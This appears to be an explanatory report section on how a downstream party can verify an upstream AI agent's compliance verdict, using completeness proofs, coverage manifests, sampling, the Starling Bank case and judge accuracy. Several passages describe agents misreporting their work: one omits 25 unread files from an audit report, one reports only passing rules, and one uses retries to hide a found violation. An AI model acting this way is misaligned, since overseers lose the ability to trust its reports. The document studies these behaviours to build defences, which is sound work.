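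Counts and marks depend on the server's honesty, but cryptography can reduce that dependence. An inclusion proof, like those in Ghosh's log of tool calls, shows that one record belongs to a Merkle tree. If the records are sorted, the same kind of tree can also prove that none are missing between two of them.

Devanbu, Gertz and colleagues, in *Authentic Data Publication over the Internet*, developed this for databases that one party owns and another publishes. The owner sorts the records, builds the tree and signs its root. The publisher answers queries and must prove each answer against that root, so clients only need to trust the owner's key.

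Take a ledger with just eight payments, in order of date:

| Position | Date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28 June |
| 2 | 30 June |
| 3 | 2 July |
| 4 | 15 August |
| 5 | 9 September |
| 6 | 29 September |
| 7 | 1 October |
| 8 | 4 October |

A query for July to September matches payments 3 to 6. The publisher returns these four, the neighbour on each side (payments 2 and 7), and the hashes $h_1$ and $h_8$. The receiver hashes the six payments and computes the root:

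$$R = H\Big(H\big(H(h_1,h_2),H(h_3,h_4)\big),\;H\big(H(h_5,h_6),H(h_7,h_8)\big)\Big)$$

If $R$ equals the signed root, the six payments occupy positions 2 to 7 with no gap. Payment 2 is dated before the quarter and payment 7 after it. Since the owner sorted the ledger by date, no payments other than 3 to 6 can fall between them.

Suppose the publisher returns only payments 3 and 4, much as the real ledger stopped after 500. To make this list look complete, the publisher has to show that the next payment falls after September. But the next payment is number 5, from 9 September, and replacing it with payment 7 would change the root. To cheat, the publisher would have to forge the owner's signature or find two inputs with the same hash, and both are practically impossible with sound methods.

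An empty answer can be proved the same way. In a tree sorted by supplier number, adjacent entries for suppliers 305 and 342 prove that the ledger has no payment to supplier 318.

A tree of 2,400 payments has 12 levels, so the proof for a whole quarter is small, with at most about two dozen hashes besides the payments themselves. Most of the work is preparation, because the owner needs a separate tree for each sort order that someone may want to search by. Devanbu and colleagues concede that the method doesn't suit arbitrary queries, but this matters less for a compliance check with ten fixed rules, since the company knows most of the queries in advance.

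Showing neighbouring records can reveal too much. *Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Results in Data Publishing* (Pang, Jain and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a personnel officer who may see only salaries below $9,000. Proving that the list is complete by showing the next record would reveal a salary of $12,100. Pang and colleagues designed a proof that the next value lies outside the permitted range without revealing it. In the payments check, a neighbour's date is probably harmless, but a neighbour in a tree sorted by supplier could disclose a business relationship.

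### Signed absence in the internet's address system

Proofs of absence already work on a large scale in DNSSEC, the security extension of the system that translates internet names into addresses. *Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014) explains them with a small domain that contains the names `a.example.org` and `d.example.org`. The domain's owner signs a record that lists `d` as the next name after `a`. If someone looks up `b.example.org`, the server returns this record, and their software concludes that `b` doesn't exist because it would have to come between `a` and `d`.

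The signature has to cover the range of records that the answer is about. Gieben and Mekking explain why a simpler design, with one signed message meaning "this name does not exist", would fail. An attacker could save the message and replay it in response to a question about a name that does exist, and the signature would still be valid. A signed "PASS" without a scope has the same weakness, because someone could attach last quarter's message to this quarter's payments.

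DNSSEC's intervals also revealed neighbouring names, so anyone could list every name in a domain by following the intervals from one name to the next. A later version replaced the names with hashes. *Compact Denial of Existence in DNSSEC* (Huque, Elmerot and Gudmundsson, 2025), a newer standard, describes how a server can sign an answer on demand that covers little more than the name in question. This prevents anyone from listing the names, but the server needs access to a signing key while it is online. A ledger's server would face the same choice between preparing proofs in advance and keeping a signing key online.

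### What a proof of completeness leaves out

These proofs cover only the database that the owner signed. Every proof from the ledger is still valid if an employee pays a supplier with a company card and nobody enters the payment, or if the owner deliberately omits a payment before building the tree. A bank statement is better evidence in both cases, because the bank records payments independently of the company's bookkeeping.

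Logs of agents' actions have this limit too. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the services that an agent calls write signed receipts to a public log. An agent that acts without calling any participating service leaves no receipt, so its owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing.

A log's operator can leave receipts out of an answer even when they are in the log. If 20 receipts match a query and the operator returns ten, all ten pass their inclusion proofs. *Notarized Agents* describes three remedies. The operator could sign a statement that the answer includes every match up to a given log size. The owner could download the whole log and search it without the operator's help. Or each service could send its receipts to several independent logs, so that one dishonest operator can't hide any of them. The published version of the system implements none of these. Checking a full download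 would take little computing time, since checking 100,000 receipts took about 32 seconds on a laptop. At that rate, 2,400 would take less than a second.

Most companies probably don't need a cryptographic proof from their own ledger. A total from the server and a control total from the bank would have exposed the 1,900 missing payments with much less work. Proofs make more sense when a third party distributes the data, as when a vendor resells a government's sanctions list. The government could sign a sorted list, and the vendor could prove that a given entry isn't on it. But this works only for exact entries, so a proof that "Acme Trading" is absent is of little use if the list has "ACME Trading Ltd".

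### Estimating how many records are missing

Sometimes nobody knows how many records the full set contains. For example, the upstream agent may need every payment connected with a certain group of firms, but the ledger has no field for ownership. The agent could search once by company name and once by bank account. Suppose the first search finds 300 payments and the second finds 200, with 150 in both.

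The second search found half of the payments that the first had found. If it also finds half of all the payments there are, then its 200 results are half of the total:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{300 \times 200}{150} = 400$$

The two searches together found 350 different payments, so about 50 are still missing. Allowing only for chance, the total could be roughly 377 to 422. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals. For example, they mark some of the fish in a lake and check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Razniewski and colleagues list comparing overlapping samples as one way to estimate how complete a knowledge base is.

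The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a payment found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. In the payments example, if the agent runs the capped ledger query twice, it gets the same 500 payments each time. The formula gives 500 × 500 / 500 = 500, so the agent would wrongly conclude that it has every payment.

Milder forms of the problem are common. Payments with tidy records are easy to find by name and by account, while both searches miss payments with messy ones, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. The overlap is too small and the estimate too high if one search mostly finds domestic suppliers and the other mostly foreign ones, or if the same payment has a different number in each set of results. A low estimate is the more dangerous error for compliance, and it's also the more likely one if people who break rules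 keep poor records.

### Sampling the unread payments

If the total is known, a random sample of the unread payments gives a firmer result. Suppose someone draws 300 of the 1,900 unread payments at random, tests them and finds no violation. If a share $p$ of the unread payments broke a rule, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be about $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on $p$ is about 1%, or 19 payments. When a sample contains no violations, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this bound.

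The exact bound is slightly lower, at 17, because the sample already covers a good part of the 1,900. The next table uses exact figures and assumes that the test never overlooks a violation:

| Random sample from 1,900 | Upper bound if the sample has no violation | Chance of catching a single violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54 | 5% |
| 300 | 17 | 16% |
| 950 | 4 | 50% |
| 1,805 | 0 | 95% |

Like the partial check, a sample can easily miss an isolated violation. To have a 95% chance of catching a single payment to a sanctioned firm, the agent would have to read 95% of the payments, which saves little work compared with reading them all.

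The sample must also be random. The next 300 payments in the ledger would all come from the same few weeks, so they wouldn't qualify. The downstream agent could draw payment numbers at random and ask for those rows, which would also stop the upstream agent from choosing convenient ones. It would need a complete list of payment numbers to draw from, so sampling can't replace a reliable total. The bound also applies only to the rules that someone tested. Two rules depend on the supplier register and can't be tested on the sample while the register is still unavailable.

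Lawyers use the same method when a lawsuit obliges a company to hand over the relevant documents from a large collection. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and lawyers review only the top-ranked ones. To check whether it was safe to leave the rest unread, they read a random sample of them. The share of the sample that turns out to be relevant is called the elusion rate.

A review with a low elusion rate can still miss many relevant documents. If 1% of 900,000 discarded documents are relevant, the lawyers have missed 9,000. If their review found another 9,000, they have only half of the relevant documents. Similarly, if the first 500 payments had contained five violations and a sample of 300 from the rest had contained none, the unread payments could still contain 17 violations, and the upstream agent might have found only 5 of 22.

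Sampling makes sense in a lawsuit because reading documents is expensive and courts generally expect a reasonable search rather than a perfect one. An agent that can fetch 300 random payments can usually fetch the other 1,600 too, and a script can compare them all with a sanctions list using very little compute. Sampling is more useful for rules that take judgement, such as whether an invoice describes the work in enough detail, because checking each payment may need a long model run or a person's time.

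## Whether every rule, party and period was covered

An upstream agent can retrieve every payment that matches its query and still miss relevant payments because the query was wrong. Suppose it asks the ledger only for last quarter's payments in dollars. The ledger returns all 2,050 of them, but the company also made 350 payments in euros, which the query excluded.

This is a gap in coverage, the share of the required rules, parties, records and period that the agent actually checked.

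### Measuring coverage

Each payment has one supplier and one date, so a list of pairs of payment and rule is enough to describe all four dimensions. Let $U$ be the set of pairs the check requires and $T$ the set of pairs the agent tested. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T \cap U|}{|U|}$$

Only tests from the required set count toward coverage, so an agent that also checks 1,000 payments from the previous quarter does not raise its coverage. In the original payments example, the agent tested 4,000 of 24,000 pairs, so its coverage was 16.7%.

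The same run looks better if the agent reports one dimension at a time. Suppose the ledger is sorted by date, and the company paid 350 suppliers, of whom 140 appear in the first 500 payments:

| Dimension | Required | Checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Suppliers | 350 | 140 | 40% |
| Payments | 2,400 | 500 | 21% |
| Weeks | 13 | 2.7 | 21% |

In this run, the agent tested eight of the ten rules it should have tested, and all eight passed. "Eight of eight tests passed" is accurate but looks perfect because it leaves the skipped rules out of the total. "Eight of ten rules tested" shows that two rules were skipped, but neither phrase accounts for the 1,900 missing payments.

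Even 100% in every row wouldn't prove full coverage. An agent could test one rule on all 2,400 payments and the other nine on a single payment each. It could then truthfully report that it had tested all ten rules and checked every payment, supplier and week, after making only 2,409 of the 24,000 judgements. A downstream agent should therefore ask how many rule-payment pairs the first agent tested.

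Sometimes it is hard to determine what a check must cover. If a rule requires a second signature on payments above $10,000 and the agent misreads the threshold as $100,000, it will treat payments between those amounts as exempt and skip them. If a rule forbids payments to firms owned by a sanctioned person, the check must also cover the firms' owners, who may not appear in the ledger.

### What agents leave out of their reports

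Agents don't always disclose what they skipped. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which GPT-5.6-terra had to review a web application with 100 files but opened only 75. Its report listed the areas it had covered, including every registered web route, but didn't mention the other 25 files. Even if every statement in such a report is true, a reader would probably assume that the agent had read the whole application.

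The skipped files contained none of the four defects the researchers had planted. The agent read all four affected files in full but flagged only two of the defects, so reading the relevant files doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In another run, a check before a software release, the same model opened 136 of 221 files, and one of the 85 unopened files contained a planted defect. These are single cases and don't show how often agents skip files. In both, the record of the agent's actions showed that it had skipped files, which a downstream agent would not see if it received only a "pass" verdict.

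Asking another model to look for gaps may not help much. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tested agents on reviewing proposals for software changes, using problems from the history of real proposals. Omissions made up 58% of these problems, but the agents met only 22.8% of the grading criteria for them on average. This was their worst result among the four kinds of problem, below their results for ambiguities and contradictions in what a proposal did contain. Noticing that a compliance report skips a rule takes less judgement than noticing that a software design lacks something, but a reviewer can't do it without the list of rules. With the list, a few lines of ordinary code can find the gap.

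### A list fixed in advance

A manifest is a list, fixed before the check begins, of everything the check must cover. For the payments example it could look like this:

```json
{
  "period": ["2026-07-01", "2026-09-30"],
  "entities": ["head office", "all subsidiaries"],
  "currencies": "all",
  "policy_version": "4.2",
  "rules": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10],
  "payments": { "count": 2400, "id_list_hash": "c81f..." },
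  "sources": ["ledger", "sanctions list", "supplier register"],
  "pass_only_if": "all 24000 pairs tested, no violation"
}
```

The hash covers the full list of payment numbers, so nobody can later replace an awkward payment with a harmless one. When the check ends, software finds the gap by subtracting the tested pairs from the required pairs. In the original run, 20,000 pairs would remain, and the condition in the last line would rule out a pass.

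The order matters because someone who writes the list afterwards can fit it to the results. An agent that has lost access to the supplier register could define the check as eight rules and report full coverage. It could do this without being dishonest, because a model summarising its own work may describe what it did as what it set out to do.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires the policy, the scope, the records (including who writes each one) and the decision rule to be fixed before a check. It also requires that the checker can obtain the records. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method, but it proposes a good test that involves planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often the check correctly returns "undecidable". It doesn't cover responsibility across chains of agents that delegate to each other, which would matter for a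 downstream agent several steps away from the check.

Writing a manifest also forces someone to settle what the request means. "Last quarter" could refer to the calendar or the financial year, and "the company" may or may not include its subsidiaries. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) discusses agents that solve a plausible problem nobody authorised them to solve. Its example of rebooking a trip specifies which sources the agent may use, such as flight data less than 15 minutes old, and tells the agent to ask if the meeting time is missing. The paper reports no experiments, but it makes the sensible point that an empty field in a form is easier to notice than an assumption inside a model.

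### Tickets and closing records

Zhu and Chang's ClaimReceipt puts a manifest into practice. As part of their study of simulated hotel sales, they ran a small experiment in which they committed to every sale in advance:

1. One key signed the manifest. It covered 15 buyer profiles under two conditions, with and without guardrails on the seller, for a total of 30 assignments. It also fixed the rules for retries, the versions of the prompts and scoring code, and the method of analysis.
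2. An outside timestamp service recorded the manifest's hash, so that the operator couldn't substitute a different manifest later.
3. A second key signed a ticket for each of the 30 assignments before any model ran.
4. Each sale ended with a signed closing record, whether the buyer accepted the offer or not. The records formed a chain, in which each one is tied to the record before it.
5. The verifier matched the closing records with the manifest and the tickets.

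Coverage passed with all 30 closing records, 24 for accepted offers and six for rejected ones. Zhu and Chang then withheld the last record. The remaining 29 still formed a valid chain with valid signatures, because cutting off the end of a chain doesn't break earlier links. But the verifier returned `INCONCLUSIVE_COVERAGE` because the manifest had specified 30 records. It also withdrew its approval of the accounts and blocked the descriptive report. The test of whether both conditions had followed the same protocol still passed, because it didn't depend on the missing record.

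This is partly why only the full ClaimReceipt record settled all 12 claims about the sales. According to the dependencies Zhu and Chang declared, ten of the claims can't be settled without the data on tickets and coverage. The other two concern whether the guardrails worked as intended in a given sale.

Retries can also hide a violation. Suppose an upstream agent finds a violation, repeats the check with a looser match on supplier names, finds nothing and reports only the second run. Every payment has a result, so an ordinary coverage check would pass. ClaimReceipt's rules for retries address this by keeping all attempts in order. One of the 11 faults that Zhu and Chang planted was a retry that obscured an earlier attempt. The verifier returned the expected result for all 11 and raised no false alarm on eight harmless variations. Zhu and Chang designed these cases themselves, so the results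 show that the software follows its specification but are weaker evidence of how it handles faults they didn't anticipate.

A manifest added after the event isn't convincing. The study also included 1,392 older records whose manifests Zhu and Chang had to reconstruct. The verifier could recompute the figures in those records but returned no coverage verdict for any of them.

A payments check wouldn't need a ticket for every pair. If the company divides the 2,400 payments into 24 batches of 100, ten rules make 240 tickets, or about 250 KB at the size Zhu and Chang measured. The original run would have ended like this:

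| Outcome | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Closed, no violation found | 40 |
| Closed with an error, because the register timed out | 10 |
| Never closed | 190 |

Each of the ten errors has a closing record, which accounts for the assignment but doesn't mean that the agent completed the test. If the verifier counted only closing records, an agent could be credited with full coverage by closing every assignment with an error.

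### When the manifest is too narrow

ClaimReceipt can't detect when a manifest leaves something out from the start. If the manifest lists only dollar payments, the agent can close every ticket and still miss all 350 payments in euros. Zhu and Chang acknowledge this, and their verifier labels every pass `verified_only_within_committed_ingress`, meaning the result holds only for assignments that received a ticket. ClaimReceipt also can't detect a transaction that someone withheld from the service that issues tickets.

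One operator held all the keys in the experiment, so the signatures came from separate roles but not separate organisations, and the operator could have chosen a convenient list. The experiment also used only one small language model, with 3 billion parameters.

It would be safer for the downstream agent's company to write the manifest, or at least to approve it before the check starts. That company knows what it needs the verdict for and has less reason to leave out the difficult parts. It can also compare the list with outside evidence, such as the bank's count of payments in all currencies. The list could still be incomplete, but one party's mistake would no longer be enough to hide a gap.

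Both sides must also read the specification the same way. Zhu and Chang asked a model to predict their verifier's results for the 11 planted faults from the specification alone, and it matched only three. They ran this version of the test after their planned one had failed, and they used only one model, so the errors may be due to that model rather than the specification. But they traced most of the errors to a real ambiguity about whether a fault occurred before or after the commitment. Two companies would benefit from trying a few sample cases before they rely on a shared manifest.

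### Plan and results in OSCAL

Security assessors have a standard way to record what they planned separately from what they did. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a set of file formats from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has one format for the assessment plan and another for the results. NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* requires every results file to be associated with a plan.

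Both files contain a section called `reviewed-controls`. A control is a security requirement, and it corresponds to a rule in the payments check. NIST's *Assessment Plan Model v1.2.3 XML Format Reference* explains that in a plan this section identifies the controls to be assessed, and in the results it identifies those that the assessor actually assessed. Adapted to the payments example, the two files would contain:

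| Section | Plan | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed controls | Rules 1 to 10 | Rules 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 |
| Assessment subject | 2,400 payments | The first 500 payments |
| Actions | Query three sources | Log with start and end times of each query |

A downstream agent that receives both files can find the two missing rules by comparing them. It also needs the row on the assessment subject, because the list of controls alone would suggest 80% coverage. The plan can also contain exclusions, which are activities the system's owner has forbidden, so anyone who reads it can at least see that the scope was deliberately narrowed.

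The format is less helpful for marking a rule as untested. An earlier version of NIST's definitions allows only two states for an objective, "satisfied" and "not-satisfied", and an untested rule fits neither well. The assessor can explain in the reason field or the remarks that the rule wasn't tested, but software that reads only the state would miss this. Leaving the rule out of the reviewed controls is more accurate, provided that the receiver compares those controls with the rules that should have been tested.

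OSCAL also relies on the honesty of whoever fills in the files. An assessor can list all ten rules as reviewed without testing any of them, so the downstream agent still needs tool receipts or similar evidence. The plan could also change, and although every new version must have a new identifier and modification time, the party that edits the file assigns both. A downstream agent can protect itself by storing the plan, or its hash, before the check begins.

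### How Starling Bank missed most of the sanctions list

For more than five years, the British bank Starling checked its customers against only part of the sanctions list. The check's scope was too narrow from the start. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, describes the case in its *Final Notice* (2024).

Starling's automated system compared its customers with the Consolidated List, the UK government's list of people and organisations under financial sanctions. A configuration error dating from 20 July 2017 restricted the comparison to listed individuals with UK citizenship or residence, who made up 39 of the 3,088 names, or about 1.3%. A report that the system had screened every customer and found no match would have sounded reassuring even though the system had not checked the other 3,049 names.

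The FCA had already pointed out much the same gap in March 2021, when it wrote to Starling that the bank's policy was to screen against British, European, UN and US lists, but that in practice the bank used only records of people known to live in the UK or have links to it. The FCA added that Starling had given little reason for accepting the risk. Comparing the written policy with actual practice had therefore exposed the problem almost two years before the bank traced it to the configuration.

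Starling found the error in January 2023, when internal reviewers noticed that the system had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers since 1 July 2022. After repairing the system, the bank screened its 3.5 million active customers again within two weeks and got about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers. Most alerts in such systems are false, for instance because two people share a name, but with that many customers, seven months without an alert should have looked suspicious much sooner. The FCA notes that Starling had no regular reports on the number of alerts and no record of ever testing the system's settings.

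The review found other gaps in coverage:

- The bank did not screen all of its international payments.
- It screened customers only after they had opened an account, and then only every 14 days.
- It screened payments with a tool designed for customers.

At least one person on the sanctions list opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023. Starling also had to re-examine 3,988,143 past payments, which produced 795,712 alerts. It finished that work in September 2024 and reported the potential breaches it found to the authorities.

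The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426, after reducing most of the penalty by 30% because Starling settled early. The fine covers both the screening error and a separate breach, in which Starling opened 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. The FCA doesn't divide most of the sum between the two. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings in full and apologised.

A simple test would probably have caught the error in 2017. If someone had entered a fictional customer under a name picked at random from a list with the same proportions, there would have been a 98.7% chance that the system ignored that name. A company can test an upstream agent in the same way by adding an invented violation to a copy of the ledger. If the company had chosen the payment and rule at random, the original payments run would have missed the violation five times out of six, and the "PASS" would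 then have exposed the gap. One planted violation tests only one payment against one rule, so finding it doesn't prove that the agent checked the other pairs.

### What New York requires of banks

New York made banks responsible for this kind of gap with a regulation known as Part 504, which took effect in January 2017. It covers systems that look for suspicious transactions and systems that block payments forbidden by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. The legal publisher Justia reproduces the full text, and several of its requirements carry over easily to the payments example:

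| Requirement in Part 504 | Equivalent for the payments check |
|---|---|
| Identify all data sources that contain relevant data | Look for supplier payments in subsidiaries' ledgers and company-card records |
| Validate the data's integrity, accuracy and quality | Confirm that each payment has a supplier, date, amount and currency |
| Ensure a complete and accurate transfer from the source to the automated system | Compare the 2,400 payments in the ledger with the 500 that arrived |
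| Test the system end to end, before and after it goes into use | Plant a payment to a sanctioned firm and see whether the agent reports it |

The duty to identify all sources concerns coverage, and the duty to transfer the data completely concerns retrieval. A bank could fail the first by copying every record from its main ledger but forgetting that a branch keeps its own, or fail the second by listing every ledger correctly but losing records while copying them. For systems that block payments, the end-to-end test must also check, where relevant, whether the sanctions list and the matching thresholds fit the bank's risks, which is close to the question Starling failed to ask.

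Clifford Chance's *The New York Department of Financial Services Finalizes Regulation "Clarifying" Transaction Monitoring* (2016) lists these data requirements among those that no existing regulation or written guidance had expressly covered. But they apply only "to the extent applicable", and the regulation sets no numerical standard for a complete transfer. A bank has to decide for itself which sources are relevant, just as whoever writes a manifest does.

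Part 504 makes a bank's board or senior officers personally answerable for that decision. By 15 April each year, they must certify compliance and confirm that they have reviewed the necessary documents and taken all necessary steps to establish that the system complies (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NYDFS Issues Regulation Addressing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Requirements*, 2016). The certificate alone is not much more informative than a bare pass. However, a bank that has identified a part of its system needing material improvement must also document the problem and its plans to fix it, and the regulator can inspect those documents.

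## Whether the judgement was right and still holds

The upstream agent may misjudge a payment even if its check is complete. A correct verdict can also become wrong if something changes between the check and the release of funds.

### Rules a program can decide

Suppose rule 1 requires a second signature on payments above $10,000, and rule 8 requires an "appropriate" safeguard, such as a bank guarantee, whenever the company pays a supplier in advance. A program can check rule 1 from two fields in the ledger, and anyone with the same rows can repeat the check. It can't check rule 8 until someone has decided what "appropriate" means for a $2,000 order and for a $2 million one. A downstream agent can review that judgement by reading the contract and forming its own opinion, but two careful reviewers may disagree.

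Some rules combine both. A bank's screening software raises an alert when a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list, and someone must then clear the alert or pass it to an investigator. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) gave this task to three open models, using invented customers and the real UK and EU lists. The policy let the models clear an alert only if the customer's date of birth conflicted with every date in the list entry, or if the customer's name was not a variant of the listed name. A program can compare the dates and allow for the small discrepancies that the policy permits. But a spelling-similarity score can't show whether two surnames are variants of one name.

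| Who decided | Listed persons wrongly cleared, of 1,097 | Innocent customers sent to an investigator, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Program that compares dates | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 0.6 |

The models assessed the date correctly in about 98% of alerts, which Huyut considers too inaccurate for a step that decides whether a sanctioned person gets through. They saved work by recognising different names. Huyut therefore suggests having a program compare the dates and a model judge only the name, but did not test this combination.

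Writing a rule as code also involves interpretation. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions, then used a solver to find cases where two trees gave different answers. Even trees with mostly matching structures gave different answers in many cases. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits an AI system that categorises people by race from biometric data for law enforcement, and legal commentators also disagree about this. Rule 1 is much simpler, but a programmer must still decide whether two $6,000 payments for one invoice count as a single payment. Two companies could compare their versions of a rule on a few such cases before relying on either.

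### What recomputation needs

To recompute a judgement, the downstream agent needs three things:

- **The saved inputs.** It needs the ledger rows as they were during the check. A hash in a tool receipt can confirm that the rows are the same.
- **The version of the rules.** If the limit for a second signature was $20,000 until August, a July payment of $15,000 complied, but the current rule would flag it.
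- **Deterministic steps.** The same inputs must always give the same output. A script that tests whether an invoice is "more than 30 days old" fails this condition if it uses today's date. The remedy is to save the date of the check as another input.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of customer-service agents in regulated industries, distinguishes three ways to reproduce a result: rerunning a task, regrading a saved record, and recomputing statistics from saved grades. The table adapts these to the payments check and adds a fourth for rules written in code.

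| What the downstream agent repeats | What stays fixed | What a matching result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The whole check | The request | Two runs agree, though the ledger may have changed |
| A model's judgement of the saved payments | The payments and rules | The model gave the same answer twice |
| A script on the saved payments | The payments, rules and script | The script does give this result |
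| The count of saved findings | The findings | The total follows from the findings |

Even an exact match in the third row doesn't show that the ledger was accurate or that the script expressed the rule correctly. But a deterministic check can reveal errors elsewhere. In Huyut's experiment, the date program cleared some listed persons when it should have cleared none. Huyut traced every case to an error in the test data, which mistakenly gave 21 listed persons a conflicting date of birth. All three models passed a safety test that Huyut had set in advance when those 21 were included, but none passed when they were excluded.

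### What repeating a model's run shows

A language model's output often varies between runs, but it is possible to remove this variation. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, use the fact that a model with the same prompt, settings, random seed, software and type of graphics processor (GPU) produces the same tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A validator can therefore check part of an output without generating all of it:

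1. It gives an identical copy of the model the original prompt and the output up to a chosen point.
2. The model writes the next part.
3. The validator compares this with the original token by token.

Llama 3, an open model from 2024, took 32.13 seconds to write a 792-token answer to a financial problem. Checking the last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, about a twelfth of the time. Several validators can also each check random segments. If someone has altered 2 of 20 segments, ten validators that check one segment each have a 65% chance of detecting the change. Checking two each raises the chance to 88%.

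A match shows that this model produced this text from this prompt. It can reveal that an upstream company promised an expensive model but used a cheap one, or edited the answer afterwards. It doesn't show that the answer is right. If the model misread $10,000 as $100,000, every exact rerun will repeat the mistake.

A mismatch is also hard to interpret. When Chong and colleagues generated text on one type of GPU and checked it on another, the check failed because of tiny rounding differences. To avoid this, two companies would need identical hardware and software, and a customer of a commercial AI service usually can't control either. For most pairs of companies, a record of the model call, signed by the service that ran it, seems more practical.

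### How accurately models judge compliance

For rules that need interpretation, much depends on how often the upstream model is right. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CompliBench*, measured this with 318 simulated conversations between customers and service agents in health care, insurance and air travel. They secretly replaced some of the service agent's guidelines with wrong ones, so they knew which replies broke the real guidelines. Models then had to name the guideline that governed each reply and decide whether the reply broke it. The ranges cover the three industries:

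| Judge | Violations detected | Conversations with every reply judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Small Qwen model trained for the task | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The last column is much lower because conversations average about 17 turns, and a single mistake makes the whole conversation count as wrong. Small error rates add up in the same way in a payments check, where an agent that gets 99.9% of 24,000 judgements right still makes 24 mistakes.

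Yang and colleagues reviewed 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed. In 180 of them, GPT-5 had applied the wrong guideline to the reply, often one from a different stage of the conversation. This suggests that an upstream agent should record which rule it applied to each payment, since a reviewer can check that faster than the whole judgement. Yang and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by keeping only violations that another model had missed. Current models are also stronger than those in the table.

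*CXBench* includes a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and compares it with one expert on 120 conversations. They agreed on 106 (88.3%). The expert disagreed with 10 of the judge's 33 pass verdicts but only 4 of its 87 fail verdicts. Yu and colleagues had used these conversations to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

Those figures make a pass look very unreliable because most of the conversations contained a violation. The share of passes that are wrong depends on how common violations are, so a downstream agent can't take it directly from a benchmark. If only 1% of the 24,000 pairs of payment and rule were violations, and the judge made each kind of mistake as often as in *CXBench*, it would miss about 26 of the 240 violations, and only 0.13% of its passes would be wrong. It would also raise about 3,500 false alarms.

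Some AI judges also differ from human raters mostly in one direction. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had ten models rate 120 excerpts from invented technical documents for compliance with the EU's AI Act, on a scale of 1 to 5. Three people with legal training also rated each excerpt. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median of their ratings for 113 excerpts. But o3 mini scored above the median in 54.2% of cases and below it in only 1.7%. A prompt asking GPT-4o to be "harsh" reduced its leniency but made its scores less accurate in other ways.

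A model's stated reasons don't always match its decision. In 17 of its 24 misses, Huyut's Qwen model rated the name as a variant and the date as compatible, then cleared the customer, although the policy required an investigation for that combination. A reviewer who read only the reasons would have found nothing wrong. Software can catch this kind of error by comparing the recorded assessments with the decision.

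### The human baseline

Expert judgement is also an imperfect standard. Marino and colleagues measured agreement among their experts at 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5. When experts disagree this much, a downstream agent can establish only that a judgement is reasonable, not that it is right.

Models have scored well above lawyers on some legal tasks. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) asked people and models to work out a hidden term in a contract. Lawyers were right nearly 60% of the time and the models 88.3%.

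In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case from an earlier experiment with 61 US federal judges. The question was which state's law should determine the damages after a car accident. In some versions, a fixed rule required the law of the place of the accident. In others, a looser standard required the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it in 52% of cases.

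This is weaker evidence about rules like "appropriate safeguard" than it looks, because the experiment's designers built the standard to have one correct answer. Posner and Saran also note that some judges may have used their discretion to avoid capping a badly injured plaintiff's damages. A company that wants consistent decisions may prefer the model's approach, but neither result shows which decisions were fairer.

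### Whether a second model catches the first one's mistakes

If two models each miss 2% of violations and their mistakes are independent, only 0.04% of violations get past both. If the second model instead repeats nine in ten of the first model's misses, 1.8% get past both, so the second model's review helps very little.

Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

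Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The correct answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible.

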